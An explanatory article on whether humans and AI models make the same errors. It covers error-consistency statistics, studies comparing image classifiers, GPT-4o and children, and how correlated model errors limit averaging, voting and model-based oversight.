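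Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether such misjudgements affect how people use AI. In their next experiment, 117 participants each made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics question to a person or to an AI, and saw after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. People succeeded 78% of the time on questions marked blue and 23% of the time on those marked green, while the AI succeeded 66% of the time on both. The best policy was to give the blue questions to people and the green ones to the AI, for an average success rate of 72%, compared with 66% for using the AI for everything.

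Half of the participants saw an AI with a name and a human-like manner, and 34% of them ended up choosing it for both kinds of question. The other half saw an anonymous "black box", and 15% of them did the same. The share who found the best policy was 55% with the human-like AI and 73% with the black box. The two versions differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which human-like feature mattered. It does show that many people judged the AI by a single level of ability, even after dozens of results that contradicted that view.

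People can also give up on a useful system because its errors look strange. In a further experiment, the researchers took real exchanges from Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting, and showed about 900 current or expectant parents only answers that missed the point. Some mistakes were understandable, like advice on where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. Others were as useless but much odder, like advice on baby food for the same question. Of the parents who saw the odder mistakes, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the understandable ones. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so an odd mistake was a poor reason to avoid it.

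## Whether people and models fail on the same items

A model that fails mostly on questions people find hard can still miss different questions than a particular person does. To find out whether a person and a model miss the same items, researchers have to compare their answers one item at a time. This matters when one is used to check the other, because neither can correct an error that both make.

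If a person and a model each get 95% of a set of images right, they are both right or both wrong on at least 90% of the images, even if they never miss the same one. How often they agree therefore isn't enough on its own to show whether they fail on the same images.

### Error consistency

Error consistency removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, calculated it by applying Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between raters, to records of which answers were right:

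observed agreement = share of items both get right + share both get wrong

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. Kappa is 1 when two systems always succeed and fail together, 0 when they do so as often as two unrelated systems would, and negative when they do so less often.

Take two invented systems that each get 90 of 100 images right. Expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa depends on how many of their ten errors they share:

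| Shared errors | Both right | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 81 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 4 | 84 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 90 | 1.00 | 1 |

With four shared errors, for example, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.33.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give a way to interpret such a value when the accuracies are equal. Suppose the second system copies the first one's result, right or wrong, on a random share of the items and is independent of it on the rest. Kappa then equals the copied share. In the example, copying a third of the results would produce about 3.3 shared errors, and chance would add about 0.7 among the other images, for a total of 4.

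Kappa has a narrower range when the accuracies differ, because the weaker system must then fail on some items that the stronger one gets right. Observed agreement can't be higher than 1 − |p₁ − p₂| or lower than |p₁ + p₂ − 1|. For a person who is right 90% of the time, this gives the following limits:

| Model's accuracy | Lowest possible kappa | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.11 | 1 |
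| 75% | −0.17 | 0.50 |
| 50% | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20% | −0.22 | 0.05 |

A kappa of 0.05 is therefore very low for the first row but the highest possible value for the last. When the two accuracies are equal, kappa can reach 1, but it can reach −1 only if both systems are right half the time. Klein and colleagues omit this second condition when they write that equal accuracies allow any value from −1 to 1. Kappa is 0 if only one system makes errors, and undefined if neither does, because the formula then divides by zero.

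### People and image classifiers

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks and with CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that its developers had called the best current model of part of the primate visual system. Ten people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. Some pictures were silhouettes or line drawings. Others combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, like the cat with an elephant's skin, and the answer key counted the shape as correct. For the 1,280 pictures of this last kind, the study reports these values:

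| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50, a standard network | 0.711 |
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet, a network from 2012, and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |

The networks agreed with one another more than people did, even when the networks had different designs. The highest kappa in the study, 0.793, was on line drawings, between a 121-layer network and an 18-layer network from a different family. Kappa between people and networks was only slightly above chance. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very likely use different strategies.

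But some of these kappa values couldn't have been high, because the accuracies were so different. People chose the shape for about 78% of the mixed pictures and ResNet-50 for 18%, so kappa between the network and an average person can't exceed about 0.12. For pairs of people, the limit averages about 0.77.

The gap doesn't disappear when the accuracies are taken into account, but it looks smaller. From the average accuracies and kappas, one can estimate how often a person was right depending on how another answerer had done:

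| Other answerer | Person right when the other was right | Person right when the other was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 85% | 52% |
| ResNet-50 | 90% | 75% |

Another person's result was more informative than the network's, but the network's failures weren't unrelated to people's.

The same limit may explain part of the difference between picture types. On silhouettes, the networks averaged 54% correct and people 75%, so kappa could be as high as 0.56. Networks that did better on ordinary photographs also agreed more with people on the silhouettes. On line drawings, most networks got less than a third right while people got 87%, and agreement with people did not rise with accuracy on photographs.

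*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), a larger follow-up, tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures and collected 85,120 human responses. The changes included blur, noise, low contrast and rotation. The participants again saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a patterned image that interrupts further visual processing. This made the comparison fairer to networks without feedback connections, but it means the study measured the errors people make at a quick glance.

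The best models matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most of the sets, but people and models still erred on different pictures. Kappa between people and models was about 0.2 lower than kappa between people. Most models made similar errors to one another, whether or not they were trained with labels. Models trained on ten to a thousand times as many pictures often agreed more with people, though not on every set.

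### Which differences are larger than chance

A few images can change kappa substantially. If two unrelated systems each make ten errors on 100 images, they will have none in common about a third of the time, and at least three in common about 6% of the time. Three shared errors give a kappa of 0.22.

Klein and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by bootstrapping. A computer randomly draws a new set of images from the original set, allowing repeats and keeping the size the same. It calculates kappa for the new set, then repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. In their simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images, as large as the gap between people and models in the 2021 study. When accuracy was nearly perfect, small samples also made kappa too low on average, because in some redrawn sets one of the systems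 made no errors, which gives a kappa of 0.

They then applied the method to the 2021 data. People still agreed with one another more than models agreed with people, which was the main result. That result averages over many people, pictures and kinds of distortion, so it is more stable than any single kappa. But every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

The overall order was fairly stable. Klein and colleagues compared the original ranking with 10,000 redrawn ones and got an average Kendall's tau of 0.88. Tau is the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap, so 0.88 means that about 94% of pairs kept their order. (The paper gives this share as 88%, but that is the value of tau.) Most swaps were presumably between models ranked close together, the ones readers are most likely to compare.

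The results for Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their similarity to the brain and to human behaviour, were weaker. A model trained to match pictures with captions came first for error consistency, but any of the top ten could have been second. Klein and colleagues had to estimate the intervals for this analysis from summary scores, because nobody had kept the models' answers to individual pictures.

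Differences in accuracy may also explain part of the human–model gap. In the 2021 data, two people's accuracies were usually closer together than a person's and a model's, which allows a higher kappa between people. Klein and colleagues suggest choosing pictures that people get right half the time. Kappa then equals the share of human results that the model copies, whatever the model's accuracy. But a model that is right 90% of the time can't copy more than 20% of the results of someone who is right half the time.

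They recommend at least 1,000 images per system and an accuracy of about 75%, and no more than 90%. The interval is 0.2 wide with 400 images and would be about 0.13 wide with 1,000, by the usual rule that width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images.

### Giving the same wrong answer

If one system labels a picture of a dog "cat" and another labels it "truck", error consistency counts this as agreement because it records only that both were wrong.

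Misclassification agreement is a kappa calculated from the wrong labels that two systems give to the items they both missed. Suppose both systems miss the same 40 pictures and give the same wrong label for 22 of them, or 55%. If chance would produce 10% agreement, given how often each system uses each label, the kappa is (0.55 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90 = 0.5.

Researchers can also compare whole patterns of wrong answers with a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true category and a column for each answer. Here is an invented one for people who each classified 100 pictures of every animal:

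| True category | Answered "dog" | Answered "cat" | Answered "bear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| Cat | 6 | 93 | 1 |
| Bear | 5 | 1 | 94 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal. A model could have the same matrix except that it mistook 2 dogs for cats and 8 for bears. It would be exactly as accurate as the people but have a different pattern of errors.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one set of proportions is from another:

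D(P‖Q) = sum over answers of P × ln(P ÷ Q)

For example, when people misidentify a dog, they might answer "cat" 80% of the time and "bear" 20%, while the model does the reverse. If P is the people's shares and Q is the model's, the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) is 0.8 × ln 4 + 0.2 × ln 0.25 = 0.83. It would be 0 if the shares were identical, and infinite if Q gave no chance to an answer that P includes. D(P‖Q) also generally differs from D(Q‖P). The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by measuring the divergence of P and of Q from the average of the two, then averaging the results. In the example, the average share is 50% for each answer, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.19.

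Class-level error divergence applies this second measure to the errors in each row of two confusion matrices and takes a weighted average over the rows. It uses only totals for each category, so it can compare systems that saw different pictures, but it can't show whether two systems failed on the same pictures.

### Pictures graded by human difficulty

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, applied all three measures to the pictures and human answers from the 2021 study. They thought pooling mild and severe distortions could hide differences between models, and that the settings for different distortions, such as the amounts of blur and noise, aren't comparable. So they graded each distortion by how much it lowered human accuracy.

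The score is a difference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones:

score = (average log-odds with the distortion − average without it) ÷ standard deviation without it

Without distortion, the log-odds of a correct answer averaged 2.14, or about 89% right, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that lowered accuracy to 75%, where the log-odds are 1.10, would score about −3.7. A statistical model then sorted the distortions into four groups, from those that left pictures about as easy for people as the originals to those that left people only guessing. Xu and colleagues left the hardest group out of the comparison with models, since people who are guessing have no pattern of errors to match.

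The severity of the distortion affected the pattern of people's errors more than the kind of distortion did. When pictures were moderately distorted, people tended to fail on the same pictures and often chose the same wrong label. As the pictures became harder, both kinds of overlap decreased, and the overlap in labels fell faster.

The two kinds of agreement did not always occur together. When pictures had very low contrast, people agreed strongly on which ones they couldn't recognize but hardly at all on what to call them. With one type of scrambling, people's failures overlapped relatively little, but two people who missed the same picture were very likely to give the same wrong answer. The models' wrong labels also resembled people's on those pictures, so the scrambling itself probably made a picture look like a particular wrong object.

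The study compared 31 models with people. Vision-language models, which learn from pictures together with text, agreed with people relatively well at both the moderate and severe levels. Convolutional networks agreed with people about as well at the moderate level but less at the severe one, where their kappa with people was close to zero for blur and for noise. Vision transformers had the lowest agreement with people at the moderate level, but agreed about as well as the vision-language models at the severe level. At both levels, people agreed with each other much more than any model agreed with them.

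These rankings may partly reflect differences in accuracy. The study divides each model's agreement with people by the agreement between people, but it doesn't correct for the limits that unequal accuracies place on kappa. Vision transformers were often more accurate than the other designs on easy pictures, and convolutional networks did badly on some of the hardest. These differences would lower kappa where each group ranked last. The groups also differed in their training data, and the study put EfficientNet, a convolutional network, among the transformers. The human baseline is rough because it used only four people for each distortion. There is good evidence of a gap between people and these models, but weaker evidence that a model's design causes it.

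### Emotions in the eyes

Wrong answers can also be more predictable for a model than for people. In *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024) tested this with photographs of people's eyes, each with four words for what the person might be feeling. They showed 37 photographs to 400 people, with half seeing any given photograph upright and half seeing it upside down. GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, took the test 200 times with each orientation.

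The model beat people on upright faces. On inverted faces, people did somewhat worse, while the model fell below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that its errors were systematic.

To measure how concentrated the errors were, the researchers ranked the three wrong words for each emotion from most to least often chosen, and fitted a curve to the average shares:

share of the word at rank x = exp(−λx) ÷ sum of exp(−λx) over the three ranks

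If λ is 0, errors are split equally among the three wrong words, and if λ is 1, the words get 67%, 24% and 9% of the errors. GPT-4o's errors were significantly more concentrated than people's for both face orientations. For upright faces, the difference remained when the researchers compared the model with 500 samples of 200 people from an earlier study, chosen so that their scores matched the model's.

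GPT-4o's pattern of errors was also similar to people's for upright faces, but not for inverted ones. When people misjudged a threatening look, they tended to call it "angry", whether the face was upright or inverted. GPT-4o made the same mistake with upright faces but called the inverted ones "scared", which was people's least common error.

Even with matched scores, the comparison of concentration is flawed because the human errors came from 200 different people, while the model's came from one model that took the test 200 times. Different people tend to make different errors, so the human errors would be more spread out even if each person always made the same ones. A fairer test would give one person the same photographs repeatedly, or compare 200 people with many different models. The four words also appeared in the same order every time a photograph was shown, so a preference for certain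 positions in the list could have made the model's errors look more consistent.

People made strongly similar errors on upright and inverted faces. Random errors wouldn't be similar, so this result counts against Strachan and colleagues' description of people's errors as more or less random. Their results better support the finding that GPT-4o's errors were far from random and changed when the picture was turned upside down. The GPT-4o results apply to the August 2024 version of the model.

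### Models and children

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared newer vision-language models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. Six multiple-choice tasks covered mathematics, vocabulary, understanding sentences, other people's beliefs and feelings, patterns in grids of images, and mentally rotating shapes. The models ranged from very small open-weight ones to GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model answered every question at least ten times, with the options in a different order each time.

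How similar the models were to children depended on the level of detail:

- Across the six tasks, models and children tended to find the same ones hard, and more capable models matched the children better. All models were close to guessing on mental rotation, though.
- Within a task, the correlations between the questions that were hard for children and for models were mostly positive but small. Children did relatively better at addition and models at fractions. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, and models found the reverse.
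- For individual questions, the match between the answers that models and children chose varied widely from task to task.

For the last comparison, Tan and colleagues grouped children by ability and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each group's answers and each model's. In mathematics, sentence understanding and the task about beliefs, larger models' answers were closer to those of the more able children, and the smallest models' answers were closer to those of the less able children. The researchers take this as a sign that small models can match less able children's errors.

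However, the divergence is calculated over the right answer as well as the wrong ones, so a model can have a low divergence just because its accuracy is similar. Suppose 40% of a group of children choose the right answer out of four and 20% choose each of the others. A model that guesses at random has a divergence of only 0.05 from these children, though it has none of their misunderstandings. To show that the errors match, the researchers would have to compare the wrong answers separately.

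Ten attempts are also few for this measure. If 20% of children choose an answer and a model chooses it once in ten attempts, that answer adds 0.14 to the divergence. If the model never chooses it, the divergence would be infinite, so the researchers add a trillionth to every share. The answer then adds about 5.2. A model that picks an answer 5% of the time has a 60% chance of not picking it in ten attempts, so luck can change the result a lot. Large divergences may therefore depend more on which answers happened to be missing than on how the errors are spread.

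### From unlike errors to unlike strategies

Researchers compare errors partly to learn whether two systems work in the same way. The argument of Geirhos and colleagues runs roughly as follows:

1. Two systems that use the same strategy make errors on the same items.
2. People and image classifiers share few errors beyond those that chance would produce.
3. People and image classifiers therefore use different strategies.

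The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first premise is true of a strategy that always gives the same answer to the same item, but people's attention varies, and an LLM's answers can change between attempts.

Suppose a person classifies the same 100 images on two days, using the same strategy, and gets 90 right each time. If the errors are slips that are equally likely on any image, the person will misclassify only about one image on both days, and kappa will be about 0. If the person instead has an even chance of failing on each of 20 hard images and never fails on the others, about five images will be misclassified on both days, and kappa will be about 0.44. So Geirhos and colleagues' inference from a kappa of 0 to different strategies holds only if each system is consistent with itself.

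Researchers can measure this noise by testing each system twice on the same items. Comparing people with each other also helps, because their lapses lower human–human and human–model agreement alike. But human–human agreement isn't a strict upper limit on human–model agreement, because a model that always gave the majority's answer could agree with individual people more than they agree with one another.

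Unequal accuracy also weakens the first premise, because kappa can be low even when the same strategy is used, if it is applied to poorer information. A person who takes off her glasses may still judge objects by their shape while her accuracy falls from 95% to 40%. Kappa between her results with and without glasses can then be at most 0.07, which is about the value for ResNet-50 and people.

The second premise is a matter of degree and depends on the sample size. The gap between people and image classifiers is well established for the models in these studies, but many of the differences between individual models aren't. Whether two strategies count as different is also a matter of degree. Two people had a kappa of only 0.331 on the mixed pictures, which isn't enough to conclude that each person has a separate way of seeing.

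The reverse argument, from shared errors to a shared strategy, is even weaker. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two different sorting procedures, Quicksort and Mergesort, always produce the same result. If someone mistypes an entry, both will put it in the same wrong place. Items can also cause shared errors regardless of how the systems work. Any two systems may misclassify a picture that is too blurred to show whether an animal is a dog or a wolf.

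A faulty answer key has the same effect. Suppose the key is wrong on 5 of 100 images, and two systems give the true answer to all five. Each also makes five real errors on the remaining 95 images, independently of the other. Scored against the key, each system is wrong on ten images, about 5.3 of which they share. Kappa is therefore about 0.47, even though their real errors are unrelated.

Pictures for which two strategies predict different answers, such as those with mixed shapes and textures, provide better evidence than kappa alone. People chose the shape in most of the mixed pictures and ResNet-50 seldom did, which is direct evidence that they relied on different features. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a network trained on pictures with altered textures. The network favoured shape over texture 81% of the time, and its kappa with people was 0.195, nearly three times ResNet-50's, although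 some of the increase may be because its accuracy was closer to that of people.

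## Whether errors cancel out when many answers are combined

Two systems that miss different items can correct some of each other's errors. Averaging or voting over many answers can also reduce errors, and it helps more when the answerers err in different directions.

For numerical answers, the average squared error splits exactly into two parts. Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from answer to answer, and scatter, which statisticians measure as variance, is the part that varies:

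mean squared error = bias² + variance

The bias is the average answer minus the truth. The variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average. Take two invented sets of five estimates of a quantity whose true value is 100:

| | Scattered estimates | Biased estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 | 109, 110, 110, 110, 111 |
| Average | 100 | 110 |
| Bias² | 0 | 100 |
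| Variance | 200 | 0.4 |
| Mean squared error | 200 | 100.4 |
| Squared error of the average | 0 | 100 |

A single estimate from the biased set is more accurate on average, with half the mean squared error of one from the other set. Averaging the estimates within each set makes the other set more accurate, because it removes the scatter but leaves the bias. Someone who saw the estimates but didn't know the truth would probably trust the biased set more, because its estimates agree with each other.

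Whether an error counts as bias or scatter depends on whose answers are averaged. Suppose the correct answer is 100, and one model always answers 110 while another always answers 90. Averaging repeated answers from either model leaves its error unchanged, but averaging the two models' answers gives 100. So pooling several models can remove errors that averaging one model's repeated answers can't, provided the models don't all err in the same direction.

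Few groups of answerers are completely independent. Suppose n answerers have no overall bias, each has variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of their sum contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] ÷ n² = σ²[r + (1 − r)/n]

| Correlation r | 10 answerers | 100 answerers | Limit for any number |
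|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10σ² | 0.01σ² | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.28σ² | 0.21σ² | 0.20σ² |
| 0.6 | 0.64σ² | 0.60σ² | 0.60σ² |

At a correlation of 0.6, ten answerers are worth about 1.6 independent ones (1 ÷ 0.64), and another ninety add almost nothing.

When answers are labels rather than numbers, they are combined by vote instead of averaged. If three people or models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If they share all their errors, the majority is right only 90% of the time. Voting can also reduce accuracy, because it picks the most common answer, even if it is wrong. If a model gets a two-choice question right on 40% of attempts, the majority of 11 attempts is right about 25% of the time, and the majority of 101 attempts about 2% of the time.

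### Asking one model again

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's error comes from variation between repeated attempts at the same question. It tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included GPQA (hard science questions), MMLU (general knowledge) and software repairs from SWE-bench.

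For multiple-choice questions, their main measure uses probabilities and the Kullback–Leibler divergence D:

average error = D(y‖f̄) + average of D(f̄‖f)

Here y puts all the probability on the right answer, f is the set of probabilities from one attempt, and f̄ is a kind of average over attempts. The first term is analogous to squared bias, and the second is the scatter. Their main statistic, error-incoherence, is the scatter's share of the total error. For the invented estimates above, the corresponding share is 100% in the scattered set and 0.4% in the biased one.

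They also combined attempts directly, taking 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaging the probabilities in groups of up to 32. The scatter fell in inverse proportion to group size, and the bias did not change. This follows from the variance formula with r = 0, since separate attempts by one model have nothing in common beyond what the bias already includes. How much repetition helps therefore depends on how much of the error was scatter to begin with.

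On every task, scatter made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median were about as accurate as shorter ones, but scatter made up a clearly larger share of their error. Yet giving models a larger reasoning allowance slightly reduced that share for all of them except Sonnet 4. This suggests that long reasoning may be partly a sign that an attempt has run into trouble, rather than the cause of the scatter.

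On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, and the errors they did make were more consistent. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to scatter stayed the same or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than scatter.

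Hägele and colleagues infer that very capable AI systems are more likely to fail by behaving inconsistently, as in an industrial accident, than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. In the post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, forum user RobertM objects that the share of error due to variance does not measure the error's size. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. The share can also rise while variance falls. If squared bias falls from 60 to 10 and variance from 40 to 20, the total error drops from 100 to 30, but variance's share grows from 40% to 67%.

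*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the conclusion about reasoning length, because the main one only groups questions by how long the models reasoned. Comparing attempts at the same question partly answers this objection, but it doesn't show why some attempts were longer. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the hot mess paper's authors, defended the approach by arguing that measured trends predict the errors of future systems better than thought experiments do. In the comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, someone who appears to be an author of the hot mess paper accepts that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

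Anthropic's blog summary says that failures become "increasingly dominated by incoherence" as tasks get harder and reasoning gets longer. This fairly describes the trend with reasoning length, but not a general trend with capability, because larger models became more consistent on easy questions. The researchers measured bias only on tasks with a clear target, and they believe the training goals matched the intended ones. They expect bias to dominate when training rewards the wrong thing, which is the case their critics worry about.

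The evidence partly supports the belief that a model's mistakes vary between attempts at the same task. Repetition removes more of the error on long, hard tasks than on easy ones, at least for these models from 2025. But it requires a task that can be repeated, so it can't correct an irreversible action, such as an agent deleting the wrong file.

### Different models, the same wrong answer

Using several different models could remove bias as well, if each model had a bias of its own. To find out, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took pairs of models and looked only at questions that both had missed. They counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option:

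| | Helm leaderboard | Hugging Face leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, average over pairs | 60% | 42.3% |
| Same wrong answer if models chose among wrong options at random | 33.3% | 12.7% |

Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between those built on the same base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

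Even independent answerers would give the same wrong answer more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and 70% of all errors go to one of them and 15% to each of the others. When both are wrong, two independent answerers would then give the same answer 53.5% of the time (0.7² + 2 × 0.15²). People fall for tempting options too, so the 60% doesn't show that models are more alike than people are. When answers are pooled, it matters little why the models agree, because the tempting option wins the vote either way.

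Faulty answer keys, which can make good models appear to share mistakes, may explain part of the rise with accuracy. Suppose that the key is wrong on 5 of 100 four-option questions, and that the models' real errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options:

| Real accuracy of both models | Same answer when both are marked wrong |
|---|---|
| 60% | 37% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 95% | 91% |

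In this example, agreement more than doubles even though the models share no misconceptions. But faulty answer keys may not explain the whole trend in the real data.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement, so they built a version that doesn't and that also uses the models' probabilities. They call it CAPA:

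observed = average over questions of the sum over options of p₁ × p₂

expected = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

CAPA = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to an option, and m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities they give to the right answer. If both averages are 0.8 and every question has four options, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. An observed agreement of 0.75 then gives a CAPA of 0.28.

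Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes on both question sets. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Like Kim and colleagues, they assume that unrelated models would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, so tempting wrong answers and faulty answer keys could still explain part of the similarity. They acknowledge that their evidence covers only multiple-choice questions.

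Kim and colleagues also measured a correlation that can be used in the variance formula. Twenty LLMs rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the pairs by hand. An LLM's error was its rating minus the human one. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had an estimated correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, the average error of ten models has a variance of 0.685σ², so averaging ten models reduces the variance about as much as averaging one and a half independent ones would.

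That figure is probably too pessimistic. If a human rater scored a résumé too low, every model's rating of it would look too high, and this alone would create a correlation between the models' errors. Because the human ratings contain some error, they can't show exactly how much of the 0.65 comes from the models.

An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), looked at 160 questions that all of its 37 LLMs had missed. Each question had nine wrong options. If the models had picked among these at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from 23% to 100% across questions. However, the answer key is most likely to be wrong on questions that every model misses.

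*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports even stronger agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the 15 models had made independent errors, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time, even with an individual accuracy of 75%.

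The comparison with the best model slightly understates how useful the vote is, because a user has to know in advance which model will be best. The study also reports that on 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right, and concludes that the group collectively "knows" the answer. This doesn't follow, because if the questions have four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

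### Crowds of people and independent programs

The classic example of human errors cancelling out is Francis Galton's 1907 analysis of 787 guesses from a competition at a livestock fair, where visitors estimated how much meat an ox would yield. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. The visitors had guessed separately, and their errors fell on both sides of the true weight.

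A person can also average their own guesses, though these share a bias, as one model's answers do. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler reported in 2008 that the average of two guesses by one person was more accurate than either guess, but that averaging the guesses of two people helped more.

A crowd can't correct an error that most of its members make. In the experiment on confusing sentences, a vote among many readers would usually have picked the wrong answer. But people seem to share fewer errors than some models do. On the pictures with mixed shapes and textures, the errors of the two image networks with similar results overlapped much more than people's did, so voting would correct more errors in a human crowd. The LLM results can't be compared with people's as directly, because the leaderboards don't record many people answering the same questions. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett's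 finding that LLMs' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

Engineers encountered the problem of shared errors long before LLMs. One way to make software more reliable is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the finished programs vote. This should make failures very rare if the programs fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption by running 27 programs, written to one specification by students at two American universities, on a million test inputs each. Most of the programs rarely failed, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

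Separate work doesn't guarantee separate errors, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each of two programs has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input, and neither ever fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 1 input in 200. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 input in 40,000, but they actually both fail on 1 in 400. Adding the second program therefore divides the failure rate by 2 rather than by 200. This can happen even if the programmers didn't copy from each other and made different mistakes in their code.

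LLMs can also fail together because their developers train them on overlapping text and often use similar methods. Knight and Leveson's result means that errors can be correlated without shared training, so a study would have to compare models on items of equal difficulty to measure how much shared training adds to the correlation.

### Research teams and AI analysts

The examples so far have a right answer, at least in principle. Research on real data often lacks one, and analysts have to make many choices that the question leaves open. In the #fincap project, 164 teams of human researchers received data on 720 million trades in European share index futures and estimated six yearly trends. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, gave the same instructions to an AI agent built on GPT-5.2 and ran it 158 times. For legal reasons the model couldn't see the trades, so it wrote code from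 a description of the data. The researchers ran the code on their own computers, and the model revised it if the run failed.

All figures below are percentage changes per year, as the teams and the AI runs reported them. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the estimates.

| Trend | Median, people | Median, AI | Interquartile range, people | Interquartile range, AI | Furthest from zero, people | Furthest from zero, AI |
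|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −1.1 | −0.2 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 74,491 | 213 |
| Realized spread | 0.0 | −0.2 | 7.5 | 8.4 | −186,075 | 1,390 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.3 | −3.7 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −118 | −6 |
| Clients' realized spread | 0.1 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 | −6,275,383 | −96 |
| Clients' use of market orders | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.1 | −453 | 981 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 0.0 | 1.0 | 21.4 | 4.5 | −8,255 | −42 |

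People gave the most extreme estimates on five of the six questions, contrary to the common belief that wild errors are typical of machines. The exception was clients' use of market orders, where a tenth of the AI runs reported a rise of 120% or more, while nine tenths of the human teams reported 1% or less. This is one of the simpler questions, since the data mark such orders directly.

Whether the AI estimates were generally less dispersed, as Huang and colleagues describe them, depends on the measure. The AI's clearest advantage was in the tails, since the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles was narrower for the AI on five questions, but the interquartile range was narrower on only three.

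These tails show how a plain average can fail. The human estimates of the change in clients' realized spread have a mean of −38,276% and a median of 0.1%. One team's estimate of −6,275,383%, divided by the 164 teams, contributes −38,265% to that mean. The variance formula assumes that all answerers have the same variance, but here one had a far larger error than the rest. The median is resistant to this because it doesn't depend on how extreme the outlier is.

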